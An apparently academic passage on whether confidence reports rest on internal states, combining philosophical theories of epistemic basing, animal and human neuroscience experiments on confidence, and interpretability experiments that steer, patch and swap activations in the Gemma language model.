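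The Check raises a more serious difficulty, because whether the answer at S is a direct cause of the report depends on which variables we list. It is a direct cause if we leave out the result of the fit test and an indirect cause if we include it. In the Gauge, S would also become an indirect cause if we listed any step between it and the output. In a language model with 62 layers, nearly every state acts through later ones, so a strict demand for direct causes would leave only the states immediately before the output, for which the basis claim is trivially true. McCain avoids this for people by listing mostly higher-level mental states, such as beliefs and perceptions, and omitting the neural events between them. It is much less clear what belongs on such a list for a language model.

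Turri argues that even in people, directly causing a belief is not enough to make something a reason for it. Suppose that a malfunction in Wilt's brain makes his belief that the lettuce has wilted directly cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. The first belief isn't his reason for the second. Turri proposes that something is a person's reason for a belief only if its causing the belief manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, meaning a disposition or habit of forming beliefs, such as trusting one's eyes. Wilt has no habit of inferring football results from lettuce, and Plantinga has no habit of taking Sylvia's presence as a sign of pain. Turri compares this to a microwave oven, which manifests its power to boil water when its microwaves boil a cup of water, but not when a wire in the oven catches fire and the flames boil the water.

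Turri also sketches a version for systems in general. A system produces a result in a non-deviant way if it does so through the features that enable it to produce results of that type in a normal environment. The Leak fails this test because the route through S₂ plays no part in its normal operation. The Gauge and the Familiarity system pass. For the Switch, the verdict depends on how we describe the result. S helps the system give a rating at all, but it does not help it give 90 to one question and 20 to another. Similarly, in the Check, S determines whether the system gives its usual rating, but not what that rating is. The basis claim is about why the system reports 90 and not 20. If we describe the result in those terms, Turri's account can exclude both the Switch and the Check.

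However, Ye points out in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* that a habit can also be deviant. Joe always runs when he believes he is late for class, and when he runs he believes that he is running. He therefore has a settled disposition to believe that he is running whenever he believes that he is late, but being late is not his reason for believing that he is running. Similarly, an internal state of low confidence could regularly make a language model write "perhaps", and the model might later choose a low rating because it has read that word. This process would be normal for the model, but it would have taken its rating from its own text. Lindsey's internality criterion is meant to exclude such reports.

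Ye's alternative is that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. Plantinga does not believe that seeing Sylvia supports the claim that his leg hurts, so Ye's account excludes the case. To explain how a belief could be responsible for a causal link, Ye borrows Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Pressing a key on a computer mouse triggers a movement of the cursor, but pressing it has that effect because of how engineers built the computer.

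Read literally, this account excludes all five systems, including the Gauge, because none of them believes anything about what supports what. A looser version might replace the belief with a requirement that training linked S to the report because S tended to be high when the answer was right. The Gauge would pass, and so would the Familiarity system if it usually answered familiar questions correctly. The Leak would fail, because a route that was inactive throughout training could not have improved the ratings. In the Switch, S would resemble what Ye calls an enabler, a background condition that allows the real basis to have its effect. So would the answer in the Check, since it only has to fit the question. This version sorts the systems as the swaps do, but to apply it to a real model we would need to know how the link developed during training, and we cannot learn that from interventions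 on the finished model.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional alternative, on which a belief is based on a reason, roughly, if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. This is close to a deletion test and has the same weakness, because the Switch and the Check would both pass.

The Familiarity system qualifies under McCain's and Turri's accounts, and under the looser version of Ye's. This is not a flaw in those accounts. The juror who trusts a coin believes for a reason, even though it is a bad one. Likewise, whether a machine's report has a certain basis is a separate question from whether that basis is good.

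### Where the parallel stops

A confidence report is distinct from a belief, and the two can have different bases. A person may say "90 percent" to seem decisive, and a model may report 95 percent because its prompt includes an instruction to sound sure. That instruction is then the basis of the report, whatever the model's internal estimate of its chances and whatever that estimate is based on. This leaves two links to investigate, from the evidence to the estimate and from the estimate to the report. Theories of basing were written for the first link, while experiments on verbal confidence mostly concern the second.

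Reporting is an action, so reasons for action may be a closer comparison than reasons for belief. Turri expects a single account to cover both, and Ye extends the theory to intentions. Korcz (2026), in *Notes to The Epistemic Basing Relation*, mentions an argument that some perceptual states can be based on reasons too.

An internal state also need not be a reason. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of this literature, gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion has caused her to have some groundless beliefs. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but it is not her reason for holding them. Philosophers disagree about whether reasons are mental states, propositions or facts, and a vector of activity at one position in a language model is not obviously any of these. The vector would more plausibly be a reason if it represented how likely the answer was to be correct. But that is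 one of the things an experiment would have to establish, and the basis claim does not require the vector to represent this.

Finally, most of the examples in epistemology are all-or-nothing. McCain allows for finer scales but generally sets each variable to 1 or 0, so Plantinga either believes that his leg hurts or does not. A confidence report states a degree of confidence, so a swap can test whether the report moves to the donor's value. The all-or-nothing examples do not allow this test.

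## Experiments on animals and people

Rats and monkeys cannot state how sure they are, so researchers infer their confidence from what the animals will give up for the chance of a reward. The influence and basis claims are the same as before, except that R now stands for this behaviour.

### Measuring confidence without words

In one method, the animal can choose a safe option. A monkey watches a patch of dots, some of which drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random. Researchers call the share that drift together the coherence, and the direction is harder to see when the coherence is lower. The monkey answers by looking at one of two targets. A correct answer earns a drink, and a wrong one leads only to a pause of several seconds. On some trials there is a third target, which always earns a drink, but a smaller one. A monkey that is sure of the direction does better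 to ignore the third target.

In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) used this task with two rhesus monkeys. The reward for the safe option was 64 to 82% as large as the reward for a correct answer. The option appeared on a random half of trials, at least half a second after the dots had gone, which encouraged the monkeys to settle on a direction before they knew whether they could avoid answering. They chose it more often when the motion was weak or brief, which they could have done just by learning that weak motion tends to go unrewarded. But at the same coherence, they were more accurate when they had turned down the safe option than when it had not been offered. In an earlier experiment, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) found this advantage even among exact replays of the same dots, so the monkeys must have been responding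 to something internal that varied while the stimulus stayed the same.

When a monkey takes the safe option, the trial doesn't show which direction it would have chosen. The monkey might also take it because its attention has wandered. *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) therefore measured how long rats would wait for water. A rat sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to a port on the left or right, depending on which odour seemed stronger. If it was right, water arrived after an unpredictable delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds, but if it was wrong, nothing happened, and the rat had to decide when to give up and start another trial. The researchers also withheld the water on 10 to 15% of correct trials, to measure how long the rat would wait.

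Lak and colleagues worked out how long an ideal rat would wait. The longer it goes without water, the more likely it is that it chose wrongly, and it should leave when the rate at which it can expect water falls below what it could earn elsewhere. This gives

W = τ ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ],

where W is the waiting time, C is the probability that the choice was right, κ is the average rate of reward from leaving, and τ, which was 1.5 seconds, describes how the delays were spread. Suppose that leaving earns one reward every 7.5 seconds on average, so that κτ = 0.2. A rat that is 90% sure should then wait about 5.4 seconds, and one that is 60% sure about 2.7.

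Ten rats behaved much as the formula predicts. Their accuracy rose from chance on the trials with the shortest waits to nearly perfect on those with the longest. After correct choices they waited longer for easy mixtures than for hard ones, but after errors they waited longer for the hard ones. If they had waited longer whenever the odour was distinct, they would have waited longer for easy mixtures after errors too. The reversal is expected if a rat tracks its own evidence, because it gets an easy mixture wrong only when its impression of the odour is far enough off to cross the dividing line, and such an impression usually falls close to that line.

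### Silencing an area

The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eye sockets. An earlier study had found neurons there, in rats, whose activity varied with confidence. Lak and colleagues infused the area with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. They had implanted nine rats, but their main analysis used only the four whose implants were all in the right place. These rats judged the odours as accurately as before, and their average waiting time didn't change. But the waits depended much less on how hard the mixture was and on whether the choice had been right. The rats waited less than usual after correct choices and longer than usual after errors. A loss of patience or motivation would have shortened both waits. In three rats whose implants had missed the area to one side, the drug changed neither accuracy nor the pattern of waiting.

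This is good evidence for the influence claim. It does not establish that the wait is based on confidence held in the area, even though researchers can decode confidence from the area and silencing it removes the effect of confidence on the behaviour. The area might work like the Switch, and only enable a confidence value held elsewhere to affect the wait. Silencing it would then leave the rat waiting for about its average time whatever its confidence, which is roughly what the experiment found. The confidence decoded from the area could be a copy that plays no part in the waiting.

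Lak and colleagues leave open whether the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence or receives it, though they think it likely that the areas that make the choice also compute confidence and then relay it. The basis claim doesn't depend on the answer, because if the orbitofrontal cortex relays the value to the waiting decision, the behaviour is still based on the value there, wherever the brain first computed it. Muscimol can only reduce activity, so it can't separate a relay from an enabler. To do that, someone would have to give the area the activity of a confident trial on an unconfident one and see whether the rat waits longer.

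Even so, silencing a brain region can help distinguish between two effects: weakening the link between confidence and waiting, and changing how willing the animal is to wait in general. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* (2019) used a similar waiting task with visual patterns. Inhibiting the amygdala made rats wait less overall. When the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was inhibited, how long the rats waited no longer depended on how clear the pattern was. Only this second effect resembles the one in the orbitofrontal cortex, and it can be interpreted in the same two ways.

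Even this distinction is difficult to make from safe-option data. In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, Komura and colleagues (2013) found a signal related to confidence in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus involved in vision. When they inactivated the pulvinar, monkeys took the safe option more often but categorised what they saw as well as before. If a monkey takes the safe option whenever its confidence C is below some threshold θ, the inactivation could have lowered C or raised θ. Lak and colleagues similarly suggest that the monkeys may have become less willing to take risks, or less attentive. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* (2024) offers another possible explanation. After the researchers inactivated the pulvinar on one side, two monkeys became less inclined to choose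 targets on the opposite side of the screen, although they could tell the colours apart about as well as before. That task had no safe option, so the result doesn't refute Komura and colleagues, but it does mean that a change in which targets a monkey picks may have more to do with where it is willing to look than with how sure it is.

### Stimulating the human frontal lobes

People can rate their confidence directly, and researchers can disturb a patch of their cortex for some minutes with rapid magnetic pulses through the skull. Rounis and colleagues (2010) did this to 20 people, targeting both sides of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies towards the front of the upper frontal lobes. Participants judged whether a diamond had flashed on the left and a square on the right, or the reverse, and rated how clearly they had seen the shapes. The task automatically became easier or harder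 to keep them at about 75% correct.

The outcome measure was meta-d′ − d′. d′ measures how well someone tells the two displays apart, and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. A fall in the difference means that the ratings have become less informative while the judgements have not. Stimulation lowered the difference by about 0.4 relative to a sham treatment.

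Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried twice to reproduce this. They asked for confidence instead of clarity, and their control group received real pulses at the top of the head, since sham pulses feel noticeably different. In the first experiment, with 90 volunteers in five groups, the change after prefrontal stimulation differed from the control by 0.06, in the opposite direction to the prediction. In the second, they planned to bring people back for repeated sessions if the first session produced a large change. Of the 17 people they could analyse, three got worse by more than 0.4 and four improved by at least that much. Nobody showed the predicted impairment after prefrontal stimulation with no change after the control. Pooling the two experiments gave a Bayes factor of 0.34, so the data were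 about three times as likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of the original size.

Bor and colleagues suspect that unstable data produced the original finding. Meta-d′ can take extreme values when someone uses one rating almost all the time, and by their criteria 13 of the 20 people in the first study had at least one block of trials like this. Bor and colleagues had excluded such people from their own analysis. When they included them, they also found a significant effect, but it came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal group.

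A null result of this kind can't show that the area is uninvolved. *Response to Ruby et al*, a reply to critics, accepts that the pulses may have been too weak or that the network may adapt to them within seconds, and it does not deny that the prefrontal cortex has a role in judging one's own performance. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* (2020), which compared pulses to the lateral prefrontal cortex with pulses to an area that processes touch, reports that the prefrontal site does support such judgements for faces. The evidence that this region influences confidence reports is therefore mixed, and even a clean replication would have done no more than the rat experiments to show that the reports are based on an internal state.

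Two studies from 2025 stimulated other frontal areas. Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, passed a weak current through the scalp over the inner part of the frontal lobes. Confidence fell, while accuracy and speed stayed the same. This is weaker evidence than the flattened waiting times in rats, because lowering every rating by the same amount would produce a uniform drop without affecting whatever makes one answer feel surer than another. Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues (2025), in *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition*, combined stimulation with brain imaging to test whether the frontmost part of the cortex judges performance by communicating with areas that encode how difficult the decision is. They report an interaction with the dorsolateral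 prefrontal cortex. This is closer to evidence that confidence reports are based on an internal state, because it concerns where the information comes from as well as whether the area matters.

### Adding evidence with an electrode

In all these experiments, researchers predicted only that behaviour would change. In a 2014 study, Fetsch and colleagues made a quantitative prediction. Neurons in MT and MST, two neighbouring areas of a monkey's visual cortex, respond to motion, and each neuron responds most to a particular direction. Neurons that favour similar directions lie close together, so a small current through an electrode can activate a cluster that favours rightward motion, for example. Earlier studies had shown that this makes monkeys answer "right" more often, as though the display contained more rightward motion.

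If monkeys judge their confidence from the same evidence, the current should alter their safe bets in a matching way. Let c be the coherence, positive for motion in the neurons' preferred direction and negative for the opposite direction. Let P(c) be the proportion of answers in the preferred direction, and B(c) the proportion of safe bets. B is a bell-shaped curve with its peak near zero, where the monkey can least tell which way the dots are going. The hypothesis is that there is a single δ such that

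P(c; current) = P(c + δ) and B(c; current) = B(c + δ).

The current should therefore make the monkey surer when the dots move in the preferred direction and less sure when they move the other way. If the current instead merely scrambled the signal, or if the monkey noticed something odd, the monkey should choose the safe bet more often whichever way the dots move.

Fetsch and colleagues stimulated 63 sites on a random half of trials. When the current was on, the monkeys took the safe option less often for motion in the preferred direction and more often for motion in the opposite direction, which moved the whole bell curve sideways. Some sites had much larger effects than others, but across sites the shift in safe bets closely followed the shift in choices, with a correlation of 0.87. The monkeys were also still more accurate on trials where they had turned the safe option down, so the current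 hadn't just forced the answer on some trials regardless of what they saw.

They then fitted a model in which evidence for one direction or the other builds up over time. The sign of the accumulated evidence determines the choice, and the monkey takes the safe option if the odds of being right are below a fixed threshold. From the safe bets alone, they estimated that the current was equivalent to adding about 11 percentage points of coherence and a little extra noise. That estimate predicted the monkeys' choices of direction under stimulation, which the researchers had not used to obtain it. Letting the current alter the threshold as well did not improve the fit enough to justify the addition.

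Two control experiments tested the competing interpretations. In 42 sessions, the researchers added real motion to the dots instead of stimulating the brain, and choices and safe bets shifted together much as they had with stimulation. At eight sites, they used ten times the usual current, which spreads to neurons with many different preferences. The monkeys became worse at the task, and safe bets rose from 45 to 49% of trials, mostly because they became more common when the motion was strong. The method can therefore detect a disturbance, and the effect it detected at the higher current was different from the sideways shift.

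Unlike added motion, the current slightly lowered the peak of the bell curve, as though the monkeys had become a little surer when the evidence was most ambiguous. In the model, the extra noise produces this effect because random fluctuations carry the accumulated evidence away from zero and past the threshold. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (2016) tested that explanation by making the motion on the screen noisier, and found that both monkeys and people became more confident.

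The design comes close to the basis equation. The current gives the motion signal roughly the value it would have had with another ordinary display, and both behaviours change to what they would have been for that display. The monkey's choices show how far a given current should move the confidence report. The steering experiments on language models had no measure, fixed in advance, of how far a given push should move the rating.

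The result supports the claim that monkeys base their safe bets on the evidence that these visual areas supply. It is much weaker evidence about any internal state of confidence. The areas come early in visual processing, so changing their activity is a little like changing the motion the monkey sees. If a monkey's brain had a separate system for evaluating its decisions, that system would also take in the altered motion and produce the same shift. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015), a review of work on stimulating visual cortex, describes the missing experiment, in which researchers would stimulate MT while recording from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where neurons reflect the accumulating evidence, to see whether the current changes the accumulation there as real motion does.

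The opposite intervention gave a weaker version of the same pattern. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) made neurons in MT sensitive to red light and used a laser to suppress small clusters of them. On trials where activity fell by more than 45%, choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1 points of coherence, and safe bets shifted by 2.9, with a wide margin of error. Both effects faded over tens of minutes within a session and largely disappeared when the dots stayed on for longer than about a third of a second. The researchers suggest that later areas had learned to rely less on the suppressed neurons. If so, an area can form less of the basis of an animal's confidence by the end of a session than at the start, and a test may find no effect only because it ran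 for too long.

### A signal that the behaviour does not follow

In Kiani and Shadlen's 2009 recordings, LIP neurons fired at intermediate rates when monkeys took the safe option, and many researchers concluded that LIP represents confidence. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) strengthened the case by showing that groups of LIP neurons carry information, shortly before the monkey answers, about whether the answer will be right. A signal like this would produce the same patterns of confidence that researchers see in people. However, this evidence still comes from decoding, and the monkeys in that task only judged motion.

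An ordinary task cannot show whether such a signal tracks confidence or accuracy, because animals are usually more confident when they are more likely to be right. Odegaard, Grimaldi and colleagues (2018), in *Superior colliculus neuronal ensemble activity signals optimal rather than subjective confidence*, separated the two using displays of moving dots. Accuracy depends on the balance between dots moving in the correct direction and dots moving in the wrong one, while confidence depends more on the number moving in the correct direction. By raising both numbers together, they made displays that monkeys judged equally well but with different confidence. Across 23 sessions, the monkeys' sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two kinds of display, but they took the safe option clearly less often when more dots moved in the correct direction.

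They recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. In an ordinary version of the task, a classifier could tell from its activity which target the monkey was about to choose, and was more accurate when the monkey had turned down the safe option. By the standards of earlier work on LIP, this would have counted as a confidence signal. But on the matched displays, with 421 neurons, the classifier was equally accurate whether or not the monkeys tended to be confident. A classifier trained on one kind of display worked as well on the other, and one trained to tell the two kinds apart had little success.

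This result bears on the basis claim even though nobody intervened. Suppose that Z(x) = Z(x′) for two inputs x and x′. Setting Z to Z(x′) on input x then changes nothing, so the basis equation requires that R(x) = R(x′). If the behaviour differs, Z can't be its whole basis. Recordings can therefore count against a basis claim, although they can't establish one. The superior colliculus does contribute to the task, however. Jun, Bautista and colleagues (2021), in *Causal role for the primate superior colliculus in the computation of evidence*, inactivated it on one side and concluded that it helps to compute the evidence for such decisions.

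The strength of the argument depends on whether Z really was the same. Odegaard and colleagues measured how well activity separated two choices, and they acknowledge that other features of the activity, such as its timing, might have differed. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (2021) proposes that choice and confidence draw on different neurons in the same circuit, which differ in how strongly the neurons favouring the other answer inhibit them. It reports preliminary support from recordings in the superior colliculus itself, so the signal may have been present in a subset of the cells. A gap between confidence and accuracy also doesn't have to mean that there are two signals. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (2021) explains such gaps in monkeys' wagers as sound reasoning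 by an observer who doesn't know how reliable the motion is on a given trial.

A study in people had a similar result. *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016) trained a classifier to tell from brain scans whether someone had seen leftward or rightward motion. The strength of the classifier's output also predicted whether the person was right, but did not reliably predict how confident they were. The researchers then rewarded people for producing brain activity that resembled the pattern associated with high or low confidence. This changed their confidence ratings but not their accuracy. Because that pattern was identified from confidence ratings, the doubt about steering directions built from reports also applies to it.

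### Finding a basis from behaviour alone

Psychologists can sometimes work out what a judgement is based on without intervening in the brain, by arranging cases in which two possible bases would lead to different judgements. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter did this in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992). They gave people unfamiliar arithmetic problems, such as 23 × 27, and repeated some of them many times. Before answering each one, people had less than a second to say whether they could recall the answer or would have to work it out. A correct answer paid more if they had chosen to recall it, but they then had to give it almost immediately.

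As people practised a problem, they chose recall more often. Practice makes both the question and the answer more familiar, so either could explain the change. To separate the two, Reder and Ritter paired well-practised numbers with a different operation late in the experiment. Someone who had seen 23 × 27 many times, for example, had never seen the answer to 23 + 27 in the experiment. If the sense of knowing came from finding the answer in memory, it should have vanished on these problems. But people still chose recall about as often as their practice with the two numbers would predict.

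This kind of case could expose the Familiarity system described earlier, which rates its confidence by how well it knows the question. The experiment changes the input and not an internal state, so it cannot show where in the brain the familiarity signal is. It does show what the signal tracks, which silencing the orbitofrontal cortex did not. Its scope is narrow, however, because people were making a hurried guess about whether they would be able to answer, and someone who has already answered has more to go on.

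The psychologist Asher Koriat built a broader theory on findings of this type. He argued that people judge whether they know an answer they cannot produce from cues, such as how familiar the question seems and how much comes to mind and how easily. He opposed the view that they consult their memory directly and sense that the answer is stored there. In *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), he had people memorise meaningless strings of letters and later recall what they could. The more letters they produced, right or wrong, the surer they were that they would recognise the whole string. Their judgements were still fairly accurate, because most of the letters they recalled were correct.

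A cue-based account explains why confidence usually tracks accuracy and predicts where it will fail to. In later work, Koriat found that on general-knowledge questions most people get wrong, people were more confident when they gave the popular wrong answer than when they gave the right one. Direct access to whether an answer was correct could not produce this reversal, but a cue such as how easily the answer comes to mind could, since the popular answer comes easily to most people.

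Cue-based confidence is still based on an internal state, but people may not know what that state is. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made this problem famous in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people explaining their own judgements often give the explanation that anyone would find plausible. In an experiment that Nisbett ran with Bellows, students read about a woman applying for a job and rated her on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The researchers varied details of her file, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then said how much each detail had affected their ratings, and other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how much such details would affect someone. The two sets of answers agreed closely but, except for the ratings of intelligence, had little to do with the details' actual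 effects.

The same comparison can test confidence reports. An observer sees the question and the answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. If the observer does as well as the person who answered, there is no evidence that the person's rating draws on anything the observer lacks. It might still do so, because two people can reach the same number in different ways. In Reder and Ritter's experiment, an observer with a record of how often each pair of numbers had appeared could have predicted people's choices well, but the people had no such record and relied on a feeling of familiarity. A clear advantage for the person is more informative, provided that the observer had every cue available from outside.

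Kiani and Shadlen's replays of identical dots amount to a strict version of this control. An observer who saw only the screen could not tell which of the replays the monkey was about to get right. The monkeys could tell to some extent, so their safe bets must have drawn on something that was not on the screen.

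## Swapping and blocking confidence states in language models

Researchers can copy a language model's internal state from a confident trial into an unconfident one, which nobody can do with the activity of a rat's orbitofrontal cortex. Kumaran and colleagues took the state that Gemma 3 27B had formed after one trivia answer, inserted it while the model was processing another question, and checked whether the confidence rating moved towards the rating for the first answer. They also steered, patched, ablated and blocked the same positions, so we can compare what each kind of intervention reveals about the same report.

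### Stored in advance or computed on request

Suppose Gemma has answered "form" to the question about the hare's nest and is now asked to rate its confidence. It might compute its confidence only then, from the question and the answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this the just-in-time hypothesis. Alternatively, it might have computed its confidence as soon as the answer was complete and stored the result, which it now retrieves. They call this cached retrieval.

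Gemma might store its confidence before the request for a report, or compute it just before the output. The report could be based on an internal state in either case, but that claim is informative if the state was stored before the request and close to trivial if it was computed just before the output.

The prompt can distinguish the two possibilities because the newline after the answer comes before the request for a confidence rating, so activity there cannot depend on the request. The ten confidence phrases and some formatting instructions follow, and the prompt ends with a colon, where the model chooses the first word of its rating. Kumaran and colleagues compared the newline and this final colon with two control positions, the token right after the newline and a colon earlier in the instructions. If Gemma stores its confidence, interfering at the newline should change the rating, and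 should do so at earlier layers than interfering at the final colon. Interfering at the final colon should change the rating under either hypothesis.

Gemma had answered the questions in a separate run, and the researchers pasted each answer into the rating prompt. They argue that this does not change the activity at the newline, which depends only on the text up to that point. However, that text differed slightly between the runs. The rating prompt begins by introducing a question and an answer the model gave earlier, whereas the first run's prompt began with the confidence instructions. The experiments can therefore show that Gemma assesses an answer before it reads the request to rate it. It may well do so whenever it answers a question, but that is an extrapolation.

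Gemma correctly answered 77.4% of 7,858 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Its confidence ratings partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so there was a confidence signal to trace. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, which means that a randomly chosen right answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time.

### Steering, patching and ablation

The steering vectors came from the contrast described earlier between questions rated "Almost certain" and "No chance". Gemma had answered all of these questions correctly, so the vectors do not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers scaled each vector to 3% of the size of the model's activity, then multiplied it by 2 or 5. The resulting vectors were 6% or 15% of the size of the activity, much smaller than most of those Miao and Ungar used.

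The steering experiment used 200 questions at each position and layer, half with high ratings and half with low ones. Steering at the newline raised and lowered the ratings most effectively at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at either control position had no effect.

These results show that the state at the newline influences the confidence report, and the order of the layers is consistent with cached retrieval. They also avoid part of the circularity in directions built from reports. At the newline, Gemma has not yet processed the ten phrases, so a vector from that position can't contain preparation to output one of them. It can still contain anything else that tends to accompany a high rating. Kumaran and colleagues ruled out one such factor, cautious wording, by using another model to check that no answer contained words such as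 "maybe".

They also argue that steering at the newline should fail under the just-in-time hypothesis, because there would be no stored confidence to change. But the newline could hold other information about the answer, such as how obscure it is, which the model turns into a confidence rating only when asked. Changing that information would change the rating even though no confidence was stored.

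The patching experiment replaced the states at the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other questions, then restored the newline state to test whether the rating came back. On 200 questions with high ratings, the replacement changed the first word of every rating and reduced confidence to the lowest phrase. Restoring the newline state worked best at layer 25, where it recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. That would bring a rating that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05 back to about 0.24. Restoring the state at the token after the newline produced no recovery (−1.4%).

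Restoring the vector at the final colon recovered the ratings almost completely, but only in the later layers, with a sharp rise after layer 30. We should expect this whatever the colon represents, because the rating comes directly from this vector, and when it is restored late in the network, the garbled answer has few or no layers left in which to change it. The partial recovery at the newline is more informative because the garbled answer was still affecting every other position.

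Even so, patching cannot show that it restored a confidence state. The newline comes after the answer and can carry information about its content, so restoring the newline's activations may have given later layers a usable answer to assess, as in the Check. It may also have restored a signal that there was an answer to rate, as in the Switch. These possibilities are harder to rule out because the experiment used only questions with high confidence ratings, so every successful restoration had to raise the rating.

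To test whether the newline state is necessary, the researchers ablated the newline's activity at one layer by replacing it with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the final colon had a similar effect from about layer 30 onwards, and ablating the token after the newline had no effect. The partial effect shows that the newline state contributes to the rating, but that the model can often produce its usual rating without it. The researchers suggest that other layers still carry the information, or that another route partly compensates for the loss.

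### The swap experiment

A swap can test whether the direction of the change depends on the donor. Kumaran and colleagues sorted questions by the ratings Gemma gave without interference. Questions in the high group had received one of the top three phrases, and those in the low group one of the bottom three, which cover probabilities from 0 to 0.3. The researchers then replaced each recipient's newline state with one from a donor in the same group and, in a separate run, with one from a donor in the other group. This gives a two-by-two design.

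Gemma can still read the recipient's own question and answer in the prompt. If the newline carries confidence, a low-confidence donor should lower a high-confidence recipient's rating, and a high-confidence donor should leave it roughly unchanged. If the newline carries only the content of an answer, both donors bring in the wrong answer and should disrupt the rating about equally.

Each group had 400 recipients, and the same recipients received both kinds of donor, so differences between the two conditions can't come from differences between the recipients. The high group had more than 400 questions to draw on. The low group had only 221, so the researchers sampled from it with replacement, which gives about 185 different questions on average. Repeated recipients add some information if they receive different donors, but the sample still provides less information than 400 independent questions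 would.

The researchers also matched donors and recipients on length, since a state from a much longer prompt might disrupt the model just because of the difference in length. They sorted the lengths into bands and chose donors from the recipient's band, which was possible for every question and for 94 to 100% of answers. On average, paired questions differed by about 1.5 to 2.7 tokens and paired answers by less than one.

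Low donors lowered the ratings of high recipients, and high donors raised the ratings of low recipients. Both shifts exceeded the disruption caused by donors from the recipient's own group. The effects were largest near layer 26. They appeared in the average rating, in how often the rating's first word changed, and in how strongly the model favoured the phrase it had originally chosen. Swaps at the final colon produced the same pattern at later layers, but swaps at the token after the newline did not.

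The same-confidence swaps are needed to interpret the upward shift. Gemma gives mostly high ratings, so a low-confidence recipient's rating might rise after any disturbance because the model returns to its usual answer. A low-confidence donor would cause that rise too, so the additional rise with a high-confidence donor must depend on something that distinguishes high-confidence donors from low-confidence ones.

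The method comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Geiger and three co-authors, which formalised interchange interventions. As Kumaran and colleagues summarise it, a state encodes a concept if swapping the state systematically controls the output. A strict test of the basis equation would give the share of recipients that ended up with their own donor's rating. None of the three measures in the confidence study does this. They show a shift towards the donor's group, but not whether a donor rated 0.05 lowers the rating more than one rated 0.25.

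### What the swaps exclude

The pattern rules out the Switch, the Leak and the Check as complete accounts of the newline. Under the Switch or the Leak, swaps between ordinary questions would change nothing. The Check can't explain why only high donors add to the rise in low recipients.

The newline may still do part of what the Check does. Swaps between questions with similar ratings still caused some disruption, which suggests that the state also carries information specific to each question or answer. The swaps show that the newline carries other information too, and that this information affects the report in the expected direction.

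The swap may transfer how familiar the question is rather than an estimate of whether the answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues matched donors and recipients for length, but not for difficulty or for how well known the subject was. If Gemma gave high ratings to familiar questions and low ratings to obscure ones, as the Familiarity system does, a swap would transfer familiarity too, and the ratings would move just as they did.

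*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Seo and co-authors in which a language model's confidence stayed almost unchanged when its answer was replaced with a different answer to the same question. A confidence rating that behaves this way would have to depend mainly on the question.

Another candidate is the model's readiness to stand by its answer. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered multiple-choice questions, then decided in a later prompt whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activity immediately after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of up to 0.94, although the model had not yet seen the choice it would face. The AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was about 0.66. If the newline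 in the swap experiment encodes readiness to commit, and readiness rises and falls with stated confidence, a swap would change the rating too. The confidence report would then be based on an internal state, but that state would not be an estimate of correctness.

### Following the route

The swaps show that the newline can alter the report, but not how information reaches the newline or gets from there to the report. To trace this path, Kumaran and colleagues used the attention-blocking method that Geva and colleagues had applied to factual recall. In their standard prompt, information could travel indirectly through the more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon, so they added a short prompt that asks for a single digit from 0 to 9 almost immediately after the answer. They tested this prompt on 500 questions, blocking attention across 12 neighbouring layers at a time.

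The table gives the approximate share of ratings that changed, judged by the first token.

| Prompt | Position that reads | What it could not read | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon | Newline | 21% |
| Short | Final colon | Question and answer | 10% |
| Short | Final colon | Token after the newline (control) | 10% |
| Short | Newline | Answer | 20% |
| Long | Final colon | Question and answer | 10% |
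| Long | Final colon | Newline | No effect |
| Long | All later positions | Newline | 20% |
| Long | All later positions | Last token of the answer | 50% |
| Long | All later positions except the newline | Last token of the answer | 20% |
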